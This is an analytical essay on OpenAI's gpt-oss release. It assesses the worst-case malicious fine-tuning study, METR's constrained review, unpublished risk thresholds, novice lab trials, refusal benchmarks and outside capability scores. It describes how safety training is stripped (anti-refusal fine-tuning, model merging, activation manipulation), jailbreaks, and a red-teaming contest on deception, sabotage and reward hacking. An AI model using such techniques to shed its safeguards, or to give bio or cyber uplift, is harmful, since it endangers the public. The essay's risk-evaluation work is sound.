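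One request was to use "best-of-N" on every test, meaning that the model writes several answers and a judge, which may be another model, picks the best. OpenAI replied that it had already run some such experiments and expected a full set to add little. For biology, its evidence was thin because it had tried only majority voting on multiple-choice questions. Unlike voting, best-of-N would also have suited the debugging tests, because a judge can compare written answers. Wallace and colleagues list best-of-N with a judge among the methods that might have raised performance. On TroubleshootingBench, five or six more correct answers would have brought the fine-tuned model to OpenAI's warning level.

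The reviewers also asked OpenAI to measure how well an open model could answer questions that a hosted model refuses. Suppose a hosted model gets 50 of 100 questions right and refuses 30. If an open model can answer 15 of those 30, someone using both gets 65 right. The open model may then be dangerous even if it is the weaker of the two. OpenAI declined because the hosted models had refused almost nothing on most of its tests, which use harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones. That reason is sound for those tests, but OpenAI named an exception, "Griffin", which is presumably the set of long written questions made with Gryphon Scientific. The comparison was possible there, and it would have been the closest to real misuse because those questions deal directly with biological threats.

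The remaining request was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the benchmark, arguing that it provided a "unique safety signal" and that removing it would leave a major gap. OpenAI also said that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.

### The unpublished criteria for High capability

ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so keeping it could decide whether a model counted as High. METR said this was why it made several recommendations about the test.

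OpenAI had nevertheless judged o3 to be below High, so beating the experts on any one test, or even on most of them, cannot have been enough. If a model had to beat them on all four, o3 fell short only because of its ProtocolQA score. Under that rule, each test OpenAI adds, including TroubleshootingBench, makes a finding of High less likely. Alternatively, OpenAI may use thresholds other than the expert baselines, or it may let other evidence outweigh the scores.

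METR asked which of these it was. One of its urgent requests was for clear criteria for High capability and a justification for them, including for the use of ProtocolQA. OpenAI explained that ProtocolQA measures an ability to detect errors, which its other tests could not measure. On the other points, it replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and more. METR acknowledges that this is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, which leaves the decision to judgement.

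The case for using judgement is good. The early version of ProtocolQA gave inflated scores, and a company bound to a fixed number would have had to act on them until someone found the fault. Judgement can also favour caution, as it did with ChatGPT agent. But an outsider who sees a model approach the experts' scores cannot tell whether OpenAI is applying the standard it had in mind beforehand or a more lenient one.

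METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, and this time OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registering a threshold means recording it before seeing the results, so that nobody can change it to suit them. METR says OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. Pre-registration may discipline the company's own staff, but it gives outsiders little assurance without at least a dated record that someone outside the company can inspect.

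In the model card, OpenAI discloses one threshold, the warning level for TroubleshootingBench, but not how it combines the tests. When a test has two human baselines, the choice between them could also matter. For example, a later model that scored 48% on ProtocolQA would be above the median scientist but below OpenAI's higher baseline of 54%.

METR would prefer a developer to publish defined thresholds and not change them for each new model. It concedes that this is hard when new tests keep arriving. As a compromise, it suggests that the developer share its current thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them. METR's request was modest because OpenAI had asked it only whether the justification was clear, not whether the thresholds were right.

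Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that AI developers routinely withhold what others would need to check a claim that a model is "below a threshold of concern". They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require papers that make such claims to meet reproducibility standards. For the gpt-oss study, publishing the thresholds would be one of the easier steps, because OpenAI could do it without releasing dangerous weights or data.

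### How independent was the review?

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to send its statement to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says that this process did not change its conclusions but that it made one material edit. Its draft passage on OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria had mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier version METR had seen. OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because OpenAI considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential.

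The removed passage therefore concerned the question on which METR was least satisfied. Readers know that the two versions differed in a way METR thought relevant, but they don't know what changed, and the difference may have been trivial. That METR disclosed the edit counts in favour of its statement, and it could still publish its criticism of the secret thresholds.

OpenAI treats such checks as normal. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes supporting outside assessors in publishing detailed work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". Some confidentiality is hard to avoid when reviewers see unreleased models and data on dangerous subjects, but here it also covered the wording of a paper that OpenAI had since made public.

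SecureBio and Kang do not appear to have published accounts of their part in the review. SecureBio has since published general principles for its work as an independent evaluator, which build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. METR's statement remains the main check on OpenAI's account of the gpt-oss review.

### Peer review and the revised abstract

The paper's peer review at ICLR 2026 came after the release and could not affect it. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the identities of authors and reviewers for many submissions. ICLR responded by freezing the discussion and resetting all scores to what they were before authors replied to reviewers. Acceptance is still a sign that specialists found the research worthwhile, but it doesn't mean they endorsed OpenAI's risk threshold or its decision to publish the weights.

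Wallace and colleagues replaced the abstract's statement about OpenAI's decision to release the model with one about limited "net new harm". It is unclear whether a reviewer prompted this change. The new sentence is a claim about marginal risk that other researchers can dispute, whereas the original reported how OpenAI had used the findings. The new claim is also narrower than a claim that the model is safe, because it does not cover absolute risk.

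## Was the estimate really a worst case?

OpenAI measured what one skilled team could get out of gpt-oss with one set of methods. Apart from random error, the team's best score on a test is a lower bound on the best score anyone could reach with the same budget, which may be much higher. Wallace and colleagues still offer the result as an approximate ceiling, and describe their aim as understanding "the ceiling for adversarial misuse". That is justified only if no plausible attacker is much better at this work than OpenAI.

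### The case for a ceiling

It was reasonable to treat the estimate as a worst case for mid-2025. OpenAI used the reinforcement learning system behind its own reasoning models, which few outsiders could match. It also trained the model to browse the web and gave it specialist data that a novice could not have assembled.

The biology scores also leave some room for error. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI's fine-tuning raised the score by 1.7 points in total, leaving the model 13.8 points below the median scientist. An attacker would need a further gain about eight times as large as OpenAI's to match that median. On TroubleshootingBench, an attacker would need a further gain about four times as large as OpenAI's to reach the warning level.

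OpenAI is more cautious elsewhere. Under its Preparedness Framework, any single round of testing gives a lower bound on capability, and in the gpt-oss model card it describes its cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds. Other organisations use the terms just as loosely. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, says that fine-tuning tests give "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary testing. But a fine-tuning test can only prove that a model is at least as capable as its score indicates, and that score approximates an upper bound to the extent that the testers are better than the attackers.

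### The limits OpenAI acknowledges

Wallace and colleagues wrote that they "might undershoot maximum capability elicitation", and listed reasons why. They also listed problems with the tests and the comparisons. These limitations push the estimate in different directions:

| Limitation | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Small training sets with gaps in what they cover | Too low |
| Basic browser and terminal tools | Too low, especially in cybersecurity |
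| No further pretraining, for example on the filtered documents | Too low where knowledge matters |
| Noisy scores | Either direction |
| Mostly harmless proxy tests | Unclear |
| No allowance for how often the model makes things up, or how easy it is to run and fine-tune | Either direction |
| No malicious fine-tuning of competing models | Exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over them |

The study's use of simple tools probably matters most in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier research in which more elaborate software improved performance by tracking a model's progress and giving parts of the task to other copies of the model. Such software is meant to fix the poor working habits that caused most of the fine-tuned model's failures. Wallace and colleagues also mention specialist security programs and combining several models as untested ways to raise the score.

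It is harder to say how much the small training sets lowered the model's score. The extra biology training added about two points on average. Either the model was close to its limit or there was too little data to teach it more. OpenAI could have distinguished between these by training on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it, and checking whether the score was still rising. Wallace and colleagues report no such comparison.

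The proxy tests are the hardest to interpret. Most of them ask harmless questions about steps where people tend to get stuck. The scores could overstate the danger, because a model could pass every test and still leave a novice unable to do the work. They could also understate it if the model helps in ways that single questions don't measure, such as keeping a long project on track.

The limits on elicitation all tend to lower the measured score, so the highest test score an attacker could reach is more likely to be above OpenAI's figure than below it. Whether the test scores overstate the danger is a separate question that depends on what people can do in a laboratory.

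### Attackers and tools outside the study

METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model and publishes the result, a case OpenAI's attacker model doesn't cover. Over several years, a drug company could spend more on computing than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and it could train on its own unpublished laboratory data. It might also remove the model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened a model's safety training.

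Fine-tuning is also only one way to modify a model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people can merge a model with others, prune it or manipulate its internal activity while it runs. Researchers have found that such changes can undermine safety training, but have studied them as attacks much less than fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues also cite evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning combined with longer reasoning can raise a model's capabilities well above those advertised. They consider this hidden capability poorly understood in open-weight models. OpenAI used both fine-tuning and long reasoning, so its estimate probably captured some of this capability.

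The worst case can also get worse over time, because the weights of gpt-oss stay the same but anyone can connect them to software that did not exist in August 2025. One of the organisers of a laboratory trial wrote for METR (2026) that outside developers may need months to build the tools and techniques that make a new model more useful. OpenAI's estimate therefore describes the worst case as of summer 2025. Many people could also try to exceed it, since gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

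### Greenblatt's estimate and a dissent

Ryan Greenblatt, who doubted that the data filter had done much, also doubted that OpenAI's biology tests ruled out High capability. He estimated a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect meet OpenAI's definition of High for CBRN, and a 35% chance that o3 would. He thought OpenAI had done a reasonable job of elicitation for a low or moderate effort, without much research into how to bring out biological capability in particular, which is far from a worst case.

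Greenblatt's figure for o3 is more awkward for OpenAI, which used o3 as its example of a model below High. If o3 was High, scoring slightly below it is weak evidence that gpt-oss is below High. Assuming gpt-oss can be High only if the stronger o3 is too, Greenblatt's two figures imply that if o3 is High, there is about a 70% chance (25 ÷ 35) that gpt-oss is as well.

A commenter in the same discussion, by contrast, saw almost no risk. The commenter thought OpenAI had tuned the model heavily for benchmarks, and said that on private or unusual tests it did worse than o4-mini and sometimes worse than much smaller Qwen models. The commenter also thought the model made up facts so often that giving it tools would hardly help. Greenblatt, who had looked only at the benchmark results, found this plausible but suspected that the competing open models were tuned for benchmarks too.

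OpenAI's biology results count somewhat against the commenter. The questions in TroubleshootingBench were new and unpublished, and the released gpt-oss still outscored all three open competitors on them. The fine-tuned model also performed similarly to o3 when averaged across SecureBio's four tests. The commenter's point about made-up facts is more persuasive, because a novice would have trouble noticing them. But Greenblatt and the commenter both argued from test scores, and neither had evidence of how much such a model helps a person doing lab work.

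### Novices in a real laboratory

That evidence came six months later, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus of a type common in gene therapy. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol and no teaching beyond safety training. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked.

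The models included o3, o4-mini and their main rivals from Anthropic and Google, all without safety classifiers. The trial is thus direct evidence about models at the level of o3. Its comparison is also close to the one in OpenAI's definition of High, which counts only the help a novice gets beyond the tools of 2021. The main results were:

| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
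| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only the last of the three differences was statistically significant. The group with language models got further on average, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

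The trial had too few successes to settle the main question. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish the core tasks. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Earlier laboratory trials were even smaller, with eight and ten participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

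Novices gain much more from the same generation of models when the task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Their scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. SecureBio had used versions of these two tests on gpt-oss. A model's high score on them is therefore reasonable evidence that it will help a novice answer questions, but much weaker evidence that it will help one carry out an experiment.

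### Why the help did not carry over

A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which text conveys poorly. Consistent with this, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. If this is the main barrier, it would also limit a fine-tuned gpt-oss, which can't read images or demonstrate physical techniques such as holding a pipette.

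In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report another cause, which they and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found by reviewing the participants' notebooks and conversations. The original analysis of the DNA assembly task counted 56 participants with access to models as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, so most seemed to have failed during the lab work. But many had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and a suitable method, so as many as 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded, compared with 21% under the original count.

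The models had often given bad advice on a choice that needs no laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect future trials to find larger effects. Developers cannot correct the copies of gpt-oss that people already have, but better tools or further training could make up for some of its errors.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a weak defence against misuse, because the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. The cell culture results give this some support, since more than half of the novices without models managed a task that the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

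### What the trial implies for o3 and gpt-oss

Given the trial's results, models at the level of o3 are unlikely to have a very large effect on novices, but they could have a modest one, perhaps even a doubling. It is unclear whether a modest effect would count as High, since OpenAI has not published its thresholds. Forecasters questioned for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect. A fivefold effect is well outside the range that Hong and colleagues estimated for mid-2025 models.

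The trial should somewhat lower both Greenblatt's 35% figure for o3 and the 25% figure for gpt-oss. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was worse than o3 at debugging procedures, so it would probably have helped the participants no more than o3 did.

But the trial was not a worst-case test either. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", a phrase they take from Wallace and colleagues. Their participants had four hours of training on language models, and 40% of those given access to the models never uploaded an image. A determined attacker might get more out of the same models, although participants who used them more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. The researchers also note that newer systems built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences and writing protocols.

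OpenAI could not have used this evidence when it released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, because the trial ran until 22 August. Such trials are slow. This one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The METR commentary proposes running them about twice a year, with developers tightening their safeguards if the results are worse than expected. Its author concedes that this plan would not work for releases that nobody can roll back, which include every open-weight model.

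### Later methods for testing the worst case

As of March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They consider such tests necessary for assessing the real risks of open models, and they worry that without common standards, developers will add superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations.

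Casper and colleagues point to two toolkits that test models under a range of modifications. One is the Safety Gap Toolkit, by Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), which measures how much more dangerous a model becomes once someone removes its safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap widens as models grow. Such a toolkit makes it easy to repeat OpenAI's anti-refusal step, but it does not replace the specialist training or the browsing. Casper and colleagues also say that neither toolkit fully accounts for the variety of possible attacks or for how much the results depend on the training settings. Researchers have not agreed on whether to measure an attacker's effort in training steps, amount of text or computing power.

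*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same reasoning to models trained on biological data instead of ordinary language. It assumes an attacker who can fine-tune such a model on public datasets or extract information from its internal representations. The second method could reveal knowledge that a model does not express in its answers, and Wallace and colleagues did not report trying it on gpt-oss.

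Tse and colleagues want developers to treat worst-case fine-tuning tests as a necessary step before any frontier open-weight release. They distinguish four levels of attacker, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to a developer's, whereas OpenAI considered a single well-funded attacker. They also recommend a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, which would leave a margin for whatever the tests miss. Z.AI's involvement makes their proposal the closest thing to an endorsement of OpenAI's approach from a competing open-weight developer. However, when they describe the staged release of Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, they say that vetted security partners evaluated the model before the weights became public, but they don't mention malicious fine-tuning.

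Refusal rates remain prominent, although Wallace and colleagues had criticised them as a measure of risk. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model, describes tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks and an outside cybersecurity evaluation by Irregular. The safety result in its abstract, however, is that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests.

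## What have outsiders found in the released weights?

Outsiders have confirmed that gpt-oss answers few factual questions correctly for a model of its size, shown that its refusals can be removed, and measured how well the released model does at science and hacking. Little of this bears on OpenAI's main claim, which is about what the model can do after deliberate fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the malicious fine-tuning study or a test of what the CBRN filters removed.

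### Thin factual knowledge

The clearest figures on factual recall are OpenAI's own. OpenAI reported these results, in per cent, for tests without web access:

| Test | Result | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Correct | 16.8 | 6.7 | 23.4 |
| SimpleQA | Wrong | 78.2 | 91.4 | 75.0 |
| PersonQA | Correct | 29.8 | 15.5 | 35.6 |
| PersonQA | Wrong | 49.1 | 53.2 | 36.1 |

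The models presumably declined to answer the remaining questions. On SimpleQA, these make up 5% of the total for the larger model and 2% for the smaller, so both nearly always guess when they lack the correct answer.

Within days, users noticed gaps in the models' general knowledge, and the blogger thezvi collected their reactions in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. One user thought the larger model knew less about the world than a good model with 32 billion parameters. Another said nearly all of the smaller model's correct SimpleQA answers came from science and academic subjects. In *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, Goedecke likewise found that the models had broad knowledge of science but knew little about popular culture.

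Some complaints may be due to faulty installations. One tester quoted by thezvi saw gpt-oss-120b's score on the same benchmark rise from 35.5% to 40.2% after a change of hosting company. Faulty installations can't explain the SimpleQA scores, because OpenAI measured those itself.

### Size, filtering or synthetic data?

Size, which is OpenAI's explanation for the low SimpleQA scores, seems to be only part of the reason. The gap between the two gpt-oss models does support that explanation. But according to a user quoted by thezvi, the open models Mistral Small 24b and Google's Gemma 3 27b score between 10 and 12%, compared with 6.7% for gpt-oss-20b. Based on the gap between the gpt-oss models, going from 20.9 to 27 billion parameters would add only about 1.5 points. The comparison is rough, partly because gpt-oss-20b uses just 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, while the other two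 models use all of theirs.

The CBRN filters probably don't explain the rest of the missing knowledge. Filtering out weapons material shouldn't remove song lyrics or television trivia, and gpt-oss knows most about science, the subject closest to the filters' target. OpenAI also reused the filters from GPT-4o, yet users complained that gpt-oss knew far less than the company's hosted models.

Several users suspected that OpenAI had trained the models on synthetic data, meaning text that another language model wrote. Goedecke's title refers to Phi, a family of small Microsoft models known for relying heavily on such text. Developers can choose what synthetic text covers, so a company that wanted a strong reasoner could generate plenty of mathematics and very little celebrity news. Using synthetic text would also reduce the risk of reproducing copyrighted or harmful material. OpenAI has disclosed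 only that its training text emphasised science, coding and general knowledge. Human-written text selected with the same emphasis could have had a similar effect. One user accused OpenAI of stripping out general knowledge to protect ChatGPT from competition, but offered no evidence of the motive.

The choice of training data is therefore the most likely explanation for the part that size doesn't explain. That makes the filters harder for outsiders to test. If the training text was narrow, it may have contained little about dangerous pathogens even before OpenAI filtered it, so a low score on that subject would not show that the filters worked.

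### Morris's plain text predictor

In August 2025, less than two weeks after the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, published gpt-oss-20b-base, a modified version of the smaller model. He wanted to undo OpenAI's post-training and recover something like the base model, the text predictor that pretraining produces. VentureBeat reported that the modified model continues whatever text it receives and answers requests the original refuses.

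Morris also tested the modified model on excerpts from six books, and it reproduced passages from three of them word for word. The sample is very small, but the passages almost certainly came from OpenAI's pretraining, because Morris had designed the modification to teach the model nothing new. Post-training had made the passages harder to extract but hadn't erased them. The result is also evidence against the idea that OpenAI used only synthetic text, although the model could have learned famous passages from web pages that quote them.

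Any biological knowledge that the CBRN filters let through probably also survived post-training, and someone who modifies the weights can reach it. Undoing post-training cannot restore the documents that the filters caught, because the model never saw them. Morris's experiment therefore supports OpenAI's decision to test an anti-refusal model, but it does not show how much the filters achieved.

Critics on X objected to the suggestion that Morris had recovered the original base model. Morris replied that the project had recovered only the base model's "distribution", with some error, and not its weights. The distribution is the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token, and many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same distribution. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure the error, because OpenAI never published the base model.

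The modified model also keeps traces of its later training. When given text formatted as a conversation, it sometimes still behaves like a polite chatbot. In OpenAI's original chat format, it can still work through reasoning problems, though somewhat less well. A true base model would not have had OpenAI's reasoning training.

### Refusals

Outsiders have got the gpt-oss models to answer requests they normally refuse, and modified versions that don't refuse are in circulation. OpenAI's study assumed that an attacker would remove the refusals, so these findings don't contradict its conclusion.

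The most detailed independent test of refusals in biology is SecureBio's *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which gave 542 prompts to 52 models, ten times each. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts. 398 prompts are requests for information that the researchers think a model should withhold from the general public, ranging from a narrow set of catastrophic topics to research with both good and bad uses. The other 144 are harmless questions, some close to the boundary, that a model should answer. Three language models judged whether each reply contained the substance of what the prompt requested, and they agreed in about 96% of cases.

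| Model | Share of hazardous prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (highest) | 96.4 |
| o3 | 73.1 |
| o4-mini | 72.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.1 |
| GLM 5.2 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (lowest) | 5.6 |

The two gpt-oss models scored highest among the open-weight models in the test. They also answered about 98% or more of the harmless questions, so the excessive refusals described in the complaints thezvi collected don't seem to extend to ordinary biology.

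The 25-point gap between gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini is surprising, since OpenAI found the two about equal on its own refusal and jailbreak tests. Part of the gap may come from outside the models. Marshall and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if the provider's filter blocked it, and a hosted model can have such a filter, while a bare set of weights has none. The prompts also differ, since OpenAI's tests covered many kinds of harm and BioTIER covers biology in depth.

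Developers can also strengthen a hosted model's safeguards after release. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46% of the hazardous prompts at first and 74% in a later test, apparently because Google had added or tightened a filter around the model. OpenAI can't do this for copies of gpt-oss that run on other people's machines.

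BioTIER measures how often a model refuses, not whether its answers are correct or useful. A model that answered every question wrongly would score 0%, the same as one that gave expert help. One model's refusals also provide little protection while other models comply, and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts.

### The Kaggle challenge

On the day of the release, OpenAI opened a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, inviting outsiders to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b for a share of $500,000 in prizes. Entrants had three weeks to submit up to five previously unknown flaws, each with a report that would let others reproduce it. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) listed topics of interest including deception, sabotage, misuse of tools, hidden goals and "reward hacking", in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task. Judges from several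 AI laboratories, including OpenAI, assessed how severe, broad, novel and reproducible each finding was.

OpenAI's red-teaming contest drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by the Munich research centre MCML. The centre's team examined weaknesses in safety training that relies on a model's reasoning. Holistic AI, one of the ten winners and a seller of AI governance software, concluded that developers need to control the whole system built around a model as well as the model itself. Fifteen teams presented their work at a closing workshop, according to Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*.

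The released weights received a great deal of outside scrutiny, but most of it has little bearing on the worst-case study. The contest rewarded examples of bad behaviour, whereas OpenAI's conclusion depends on how capable the model is. The contest's listed topics did not include help with biological threats, and entrants tested the smaller model, while OpenAI had fine-tuned the larger one. The findings also came too late to affect the release.

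### Independent capability scores

The best independent capability figures come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which used gpt-oss as a reference when it evaluated three DeepSeek models in September 2025. It ran 19 benchmarks on those three and four American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, under a common jailbreak, the American models answered 8% of overtly malicious requests and DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94%. The 8% figure combines gpt-oss with hosted models and applies only to unmodified models.

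The capability scores are more useful. CAISI published them again in December 2025, in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer Chinese open-weight model. A selection, in per cent:

| Test | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known software flaws (CVE-Bench) | 42.2 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Security puzzles (Cybench) | 49.5 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
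| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.6 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA) | 71.2 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |

gpt-oss did worst of all seven models in CAISI's full table on both GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which agrees with what users said about its knowledge. At hacking it did better than every DeepSeek model, with a lead of 14 points over R1-0528 on Cybench and 6 on CVE-Bench. These leads suggest that gpt-oss was a step up in hacking from R1-0528, which OpenAI had at first used as its main open-weight comparison in biology. CVE-Bench also covers something OpenAI's puzzles did not, because it uses publicly documented flaws in real software instead of flaws planted for a contest.

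CAISI's scores for gpt-oss may be too low. They are below those OpenAI reported for the larger model at its highest reasoning effort, by 9 points on GPQA and 20 points on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI's table lists the model only as "gpt-oss", and the two organisations may have used different reasoning settings or software. In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% on GPQA at high effort and 67.1% at low effort. CAISI's independent test of the released model is therefore no closer to a worst case than OpenAI's own, and is probably further from it.

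Independent figures for dangerous biology are scarcer. SecureBio now runs a public dashboard of its biology scores for models from nine companies, all tested under identical configurations. When it announced the dashboard, SecureBio reported that frontier models have passed human expert baselines, but it gave no results for gpt-oss. The scores SecureBio produced with OpenAI before the release remain the main outside evidence on the fine-tuned model in biology.

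### What a repeat would take

Anyone who wanted to check OpenAI's results would have to fine-tune the model themselves. Many research groups could afford the cheaper part of this work, which is to remove the refusals, connect a browser and run ProtocolQA, whose original questions are public. The first two steps brought most of the gain OpenAI measured in biology, so repeating even this part would be a useful check.

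Repeating the full fine-tuning study would be much harder. It would require a reinforcement learning system that can train a reasoning model to use tools, a computing budget that could reach seven figures, and training exercises written by specialists. An outside group would also need OpenAI's cooperation to compare scores directly, because two of OpenAI's biology tests use questions that have never been online. Spending so much on gpt-oss becomes harder to justify as stronger open models appear, such as GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) judged probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

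Testing the filters would cost less, but a low score on questions about dangerous pathogens would prove little, since gpt-oss lacks facts on many subjects. The researchers would need a comparison model and two equally difficult sets of questions, one on ordinary biology and one on topics that the filters probably targeted. If gpt-oss trailed the other model by 5 points on the ordinary questions and by 20 on the sensitive ones, the extra 15 points would be evidence of filtering, though the other model's training data could also explain some of it. The researchers would have to use an anti-refusal version of gpt-oss without web access, so that neither refusals nor searches affected the scores.

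Outsiders could also train gpt-oss further on harmless papers close to the filtered subjects, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their own models, and see whether it improved faster on those subjects than on ordinary biology. A large difference would suggest that the filters had removed knowledge an attacker could put back.

The results of either experiment would be risky to publish. An attacker could use a detailed list of gaps in gpt-oss's knowledge to decide which documents to collect, and a successfully retrained model would be the kind of model OpenAI chose not to release. Researchers could publish the overall size of the effect and share the topics only with OpenAI and government evaluators, but that would make their results harder to check.

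## Did the release add to the risk from open models?

In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might contribute "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing what open models could do. The release may have added more risk in cybersecurity, where OpenAI did not compare gpt-oss with other open models. OpenAI argues that an attacker who can already download a model about as good as gpt-oss gains little from having another one. The strength of that argument depends on which open models OpenAI compared with gpt-oss, and on how and when it tested them.

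### A comparison that moved during the study

DeepSeek R1-0528 was at first the main open-weight rival. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out before the study ended and changed gpt-oss's standing on some tests but not others. The table shows gpt-oss's lead in each comparison, in percentage points, calculated from the scores Wallace and colleagues reported. A minus sign means gpt-oss was behind.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against R1-0528 alone | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the best of the three rivals | Anti-refusal gpt-oss without browsing against the best of the three |
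|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions | −2.9 | −5.3 | −14.3 |
| Tacit knowledge | +7.0 | +1.1 | −7.6 |
| ProtocolQA | +4.4 | +4.4 | −1.3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | +7.3 | +7.3 | +5.3 |

Kimi K2 almost closed the gap on tacit knowledge, and Qwen3 Thinking extended the lead that R1-0528 already had on the long written questions. R1-0528 remained the best of the three on the two debugging tests. The two newer models therefore strengthened OpenAI's argument about written knowledge but not about laboratory troubleshooting.

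OpenAI still relied on Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 in its public case. The Decoder summarised OpenAI as saying that these models already offered similar performance. SecureBio had finished its tests before either model came out, so its finding that gpt-oss was 3 to 5 points ahead applies only to DeepSeek's model with browsing.

If OpenAI had kept to its original schedule, R1-0528 would have been its only comparison, and gpt-oss would have led by about 7 points on two of the four tests. Waiting a few weeks made the release look less consequential without making the model safer. A developer judged by this measure can improve its case by letting a competitor release a model first.

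### How fair was the comparison?

OpenAI's own tests favoured gpt-oss, because the three rival models had neither biology training nor web access. Browsing and biology training together raised gpt-oss's average on the four tests by 6.4 points. As a rough correction, adding the same gain to R1-0528 would raise its average from 46.3% to 52.7%, above the fine-tuned gpt-oss's 50.3%. R1 might gain even more. On three of SecureBio's tests, Perplexity Deep Research, the stand-in for R1 with a browser, scored 8.1 points higher on average than R1-0528 without one, while browsing added 4.6 points for gpt-oss. Perplexity may have changed the model in other ways, so browsing may not explain the whole difference.

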